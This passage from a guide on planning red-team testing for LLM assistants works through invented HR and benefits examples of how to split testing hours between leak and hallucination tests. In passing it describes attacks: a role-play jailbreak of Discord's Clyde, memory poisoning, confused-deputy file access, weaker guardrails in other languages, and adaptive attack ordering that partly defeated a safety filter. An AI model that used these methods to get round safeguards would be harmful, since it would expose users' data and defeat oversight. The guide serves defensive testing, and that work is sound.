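For the HR assistant, that is 50 + 10 × ln(300,000 ÷ 18,000), or about 78 hours on disclosure.

| Deployment | Disclosure loss | Hallucination loss | Best split (disclosure / hallucination) | Split in proportion to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR assistant | $300,000 | $18,000 | 78 / 22 | 94 / 6 |
| Benefits assistant | $1,000 | $288,000 | 0 / 100 | Under 1 / over 99 |
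| Benefits assistant with account access | $300,000 | $288,000 | 50 / 50 | 51 / 49 |

For the benefits assistant, the formula gives 107 hours for hallucination, more than the team has. Even the hundredth of those hours is worth about $97 × *m*, compared with $50 × *m* for the first hour on disclosure.

With 100 hours of testing, the exact split makes little difference. If half the loss is fixable, the 78–22 split for the HR assistant removes only about $2,000 a year more than the 94–6 split. An even split would remove 95 per cent as much loss as the best one. The split matters more for a team with only 20 hours. It should spend all of them on disclosure, since dividing them equally would remove only two-thirds as much loss.

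The fixable share can also decide a close case. Suppose the agency could fix 90 per cent of the loss from leaked accounts but only 30 per cent of the loss from false answers. It should then compare *L* × *m* for each harm instead of *L*, and the 50–50 split becomes 61–39 in favour of disclosure. If the fixable shares were equal but hallucination tests took twice as long to make the same progress, the best split would be 43–57 in favour of hallucination, because those tests would still be finding faults after the leak tests had mostly stopped.

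### Why every harm needs a minimum share

Under the model, the benefits assistant gets no leak tests, but that result depends on a guess that each leak costs $10. If each leak cost $20, the first hour of leak testing would be worth slightly more than the hundredth hour of hallucination testing. If claimants often typed in details of their illnesses or immigration status, and the average leak cost $1,000, the best split would be 39 hours on leaks and 61 on hallucination.

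Suppose the agency sets aside 10 hours for leak tests anyway. If its estimates are right, its testing as a whole removes about $870 × *m* less loss a year. If a leak really costs $1,000, those 10 hours remove about $39,000 × *m* of disclosure loss, and the agency removes only about $1,300 × *m* less loss elsewhere. The leak tests are worth running if the higher figure has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being right. They also give the agency a chance to discover that its leak estimate is wrong.

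OWASP warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom see them. It recommends setting minimum coverage before testing starts and reporting every untested area as a finding. If the agency reports that it did not check the conversation logs, readers will know that a lack of reported log failures does not mean the logs passed.

Without a written minimum, testers may spend their time on whatever is easiest to break. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-team exercises, mostly run by AI companies. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and risks that were harder to test may have gone untested. A tester at the benefits agency could spend a day producing wrong answers about office hours and never reach a complicated housing claim.

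*CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that scans every risk category once before returning to those with recent failures or high scores. Its later choices are partly random, so it keeps exploring as well as following up known weaknesses. A human team could do something similar by dividing its first 20 hours equally, then using the results to update its loss estimates and allocate the other 80. IMDA suggests that a team without the resources for a full set of tests should run a suitable subset, and consider paying for more if the results are poor.

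OWASP doesn't say how large the minimum should be. A reasonable minimum is enough time to run the tests most likely to prove the ranking wrong. For the benefits assistant, the short leak test of its logs and other users' answers should fit in 10 hours.

### Security flaws or ordinary use

A team that hasn't ranked its harms may fall back on a general rule, but experts disagree on which one. Based on the teams it talks to, Promptfoo advises focusing on technical security flaws because problems in the models themselves are easing and do less damage. It also notes that most developers build on somebody else's model, so the greatest technical risks probably lie in what they connect to it.

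Promptfoo sells security tests, so it has a reason to recommend them. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, and a model developer has a reason to say that model problems are improving, though Promptfoo may have written its advice before the deal. The evidence may also be skewed, because teams that talk to a maker of security tools are more likely than most to have security problems.

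Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming now focuses so much on technical flaws that it neglects its original purpose, which was to question a plan's assumptions. They want the team to ask whether the system serves people's interests and whether it could work against them. Engineers can't answer those questions alone, so the researchers want policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists to take part. They also want tests to cover effects that appear over time, such as changes in how users behave.

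The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* give another reason to look beyond successful attacks. One practitioner said that a model may answer a dangerous request with instructions that don't work, so the attack succeeds but nobody is in danger. Another struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. A team that counts successful attacks without considering where people will use the system can easily misjudge the harm.

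Majumdar and colleagues don't test whether broader teams prevent more harm, and they admit that their approach is hard to coordinate. But Promptfoo doesn't provide a comparison either. Its guide also says that the right focus depends on the application and industry, so the two sides disagree less than their general advice suggests.

The better default depends on whether the worst harm can happen only if a technical boundary fails. That is true of the HR assistant, because Dana can't read the salary review unless the permission check is missing or broken. Promptfoo's advice is right for this kind of system, even if an ordinary employee discovers the flaw by asking an innocent question. It is also a good default for agents that read untrusted text and can act on private data.

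Majumdar and colleagues are right about the benefits assistant, because a claimant can lose money without anyone breaching a security boundary, and even a good model can give wrong answers when it relies on an outdated page. The team needs a benefits adviser more than another security specialist, as the gap between votes and incidents in OWASP's ranking also suggested. Once the assistant can open claimants' accounts, the agency needs both kinds of expertise.

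### When a fix removes more than another test

Testing reduces losses only when somebody fixes the faults it finds, and some faults are visible before testing begins. If the map of the HR assistant shows that the search has no permission check, the company doesn't need 78 hours of leak tests to confirm the fault before fixing it.

Suppose the company can add a permission check in 30 hours, and the check stops 95 per cent of leaks. The disclosure loss falls from $300,000 to $15,000, slightly less than the $18,000 loss from hallucination. The model would then divide the remaining 70 hours into 33 for disclosure and 37 for hallucination. If testing can fix half of each loss, the two plans compare as follows:

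| Use of 100 hours (invented figures) | Loss removed per year |
|---|---|
| 78 on leak tests, 22 on hallucination tests | $153,000 |
| 30 on the permission check, 33 on leak tests, 37 on hallucination tests | $299,000 |

This comparison slightly understates the value of testing, since a tester would probably discover in the first hour that the check was missing, and the company could then build it. But it shows how much time the company could waste by continuing to attack a system with a known flaw.

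OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a related fault called the confused deputy. The HR assistant might open files through its own account, which can read everything, instead of the employee's account. Dana could then get it to fetch a file she can't open herself. OWASP recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and checking that the requester has permission for that access. Its testing guide adds that a control that exists only in the system prompt is not enforced against injection.

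Removing data can work even better than guarding it. The agency could give the benefits assistant only the date of a claimant's next payment instead of access to the whole account. If a leaked date costs $20 instead of $3,000, the disclosure loss falls from $300,000 to $2,000. The team could then spend nearly all its time on hallucination again, keeping only the minimum share for leak tests.

False answers are harder to eliminate in this way. The agency can delete outdated pages and use an ordinary program to calculate entitlements where the rules are simple. But it can't remove every question the model might misunderstand, so it still needs testing to find the ones that lead to false answers.

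IMDA warns that changing the system prompt to stop one kind of failure may create others, and advises rerunning the full set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests that testers first explore freely, then turn a selection of their successful attacks into repeatable tests. The company could run these automatically with every new version, leaving its testers more time to look for undiscovered faults.

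Someone has to be responsible for each fix. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance if the organisation doesn't track its findings, act on them and check that the fixes work. At the benefits agency, for example, the testers may find an outdated page that only the web team can edit. If the web team hasn't agreed in advance to make such corrections, claimants may keep getting the old income limit for months after the tests exposed the error.

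### Changes that require a new ranking

IMDA recommends testing again at scheduled reviews, after user feedback and after significant changes to the application. For a scheduled review, it suggests running a smaller, targeted set of the original tests. After a significant change, it suggests repeating the same tests to see whether the results differ.

Repeating the same tests works well when the agency switches to a new version of the model, because the possible harms are the same and only their rates may have changed. It isn't enough when a change creates a new harm. After adding account access, the agency could get a correct answer to every original question and still not know whether one claimant can see another's address. It needs to redo the ranking and then write new tests.

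| Change | Example | How it could alter the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The benefits assistant opens claimants' accounts | A leak costs far more |
| New tool | The HR assistant sends emails without approval | Nobody can stop a leak or a false statement before it goes out |
| Memory | The HR assistant remembers earlier conversations | Private facts and old errors can reappear in later answers |
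| New audience | The company opens the HR assistant to contractors | More people lack permission for the files, and fewer know whom to ask about a doubtful answer |
| New language | The agency offers the benefits assistant in Chinese | Both failure rates may differ, and claimants may be unable to check the English rules |
| New model | The developer installs a newer version | Both failure rates may rise or fall |
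| New outside provider, or new terms | A different company hosts the model | Different people may read or keep the text |
| New rules | The government raises an income limit | Answers that used to be correct become false |

Memory and tools deserve particular attention because OWASP calls them two key routes for attacks on agents. An attacker who gets false or malicious text into an agent's memory may influence answers long after the original conversation. An agent can also combine tools in unexpected ways, for example by fetching sensitive data with one and including it in an answer the user can see. Testing each tool separately may miss this, so the company should test a new tool together with those the assistant already has.

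Protection against leaks, like accuracy, can be weaker in a new language. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) suggests that in languages with less training data, a model may fail to link "special words" and "protected information" to the same secret, which could make its guardrails easier to get around. These observations are early, and IMDA plans to publish detailed findings later, but they are a good reason not to assume that results in English apply to other languages.

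The team also needs a way to hear about changes. According to Promptfoo, the chat platform Discord required an evaluation for every change to the prompts or workflow of its chatbot, Clyde. The company with the HR assistant could adopt the same rule, but it would not cover everything in the table. Somebody in HR may open the assistant to contractors without changing its software, and a provider can change its terms without the company doing anything.

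### How a stale plan shows itself

A testing plan can go out of date even if the test results stay the same. Suppose the benefits assistant's error rates stay at 2 per cent for simple questions and 12 per cent for complicated claims, but a large local employer closes and complicated claims rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the answers. The overall error rate rises only from 3 to 4 per cent, but the yearly hallucination loss almost doubles, from $936,000 to about $1.8 million. Repeating the old tests would give the same error rate for each kind of question, so the agency would notice the problem only if it also tracked what claimants were asking.

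Other signs that the plan needs revising are easier to spot. Calls to the helpline about wrong answers may increase while the test scores stay the same. The logs may contain many questions on a subject the plan doesn't cover. The list of tools in the plan may no longer match the software, or testers may still be marking answers by last year's rules. If several months of testing find nothing new, the system may have improved, or the testers may be repeating tests for problems the developers have already fixed.

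User satisfaction can fail to reveal problems. Discord launched Clyde in March 2023 on a small percentage of its servers, and Promptfoo reports that 74 per cent of the moderators who used it were happy with it. But users soon got it to produce forbidden content by presenting their requests as role play. Majumdar and colleagues add that many organisations monitor basic technical measures but miss a gradual decline in quality, and that frequent false alarms can lead staff to overlook real ones.

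Attack tests can also become outdated when the system changes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried known attacks on GPT-5.2 in a fixed order based on their past success. Within five attempts, they succeeded for 77 per cent of harmful requests, but for only 19 per cent after the researchers added a safety filter. With the filter still in place, success rose to about 35 per cent when the researchers chose the order using a language model's advice and feedback from current results as well as past success. The filter did block some attacks, but a team that kept to the old order would have thought it was considerably better than it was.

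When revising a plan, the team should also review the tests it left out. OWASP advises setting aside attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, instead of deleting them, because the context and its risk tolerance may change. Trying to extract account details is pointless while the benefits assistant holds none, but the agency will need that test as soon as it connects the assistant to the accounts.

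### A short test plan

Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning a red-team exercise. The questions cover which version of the system the team will test, why the team chose one weakness over others, how much risk is acceptable, who is on the team and who will carry out the fixes. The plan below answers most of them for the benefits assistant before it has account access. It reserves 10 of the 100 hours for disclosure and uses the allocation formula to divide the other 90 between simple questions and complicated claims, which it treats as separate harms. Simple questions have yearly losses of $43,200 and get about 15 hours, while complicated claims have yearly losses of $892,800 and get about 75.

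| Item | Plan for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| System | The version due to launch in January, with its search, filters and current web pages |
| Main harm | A claimant loses money or misses a deadline because of a false answer |
| Complicated claims: 75 hours | Questions that helpline staff often hear, including false premises, conflicting pages and benefits run by other agencies |
| Simple questions: 15 hours | A random sample of questions about office hours, forms and contact details |
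| Disclosure: 10 hours | Invented personal details typed into one conversation, then searches for them in the logs and in other users' answers |
| Pass marks | No more errors than helpline staff make on the same questions; no details from one conversation in another; an investigation of every wrong deadline |
| People | Two testers, a benefits adviser to mark the answers, and a helpline supervisor to help write the questions |
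| Fixes | The web team corrects pages and the developer corrects the search; the testers then repeat the full set |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; deliberate attempts to provoke embarrassing answers |
| New ranking | Before any change to data, tools, memory, audience, language, model or provider; when the benefit rules change; if complicated claims exceed 15 per cent of questions; otherwise after six months |

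The agency should publish the assistant in English only until it has tested other languages, and should tell whoever approves the launch about both gaps. If it later decides to connect claimants' accounts, it should write a new plan before doing so, because 10 hours of leak tests would then be far too little.
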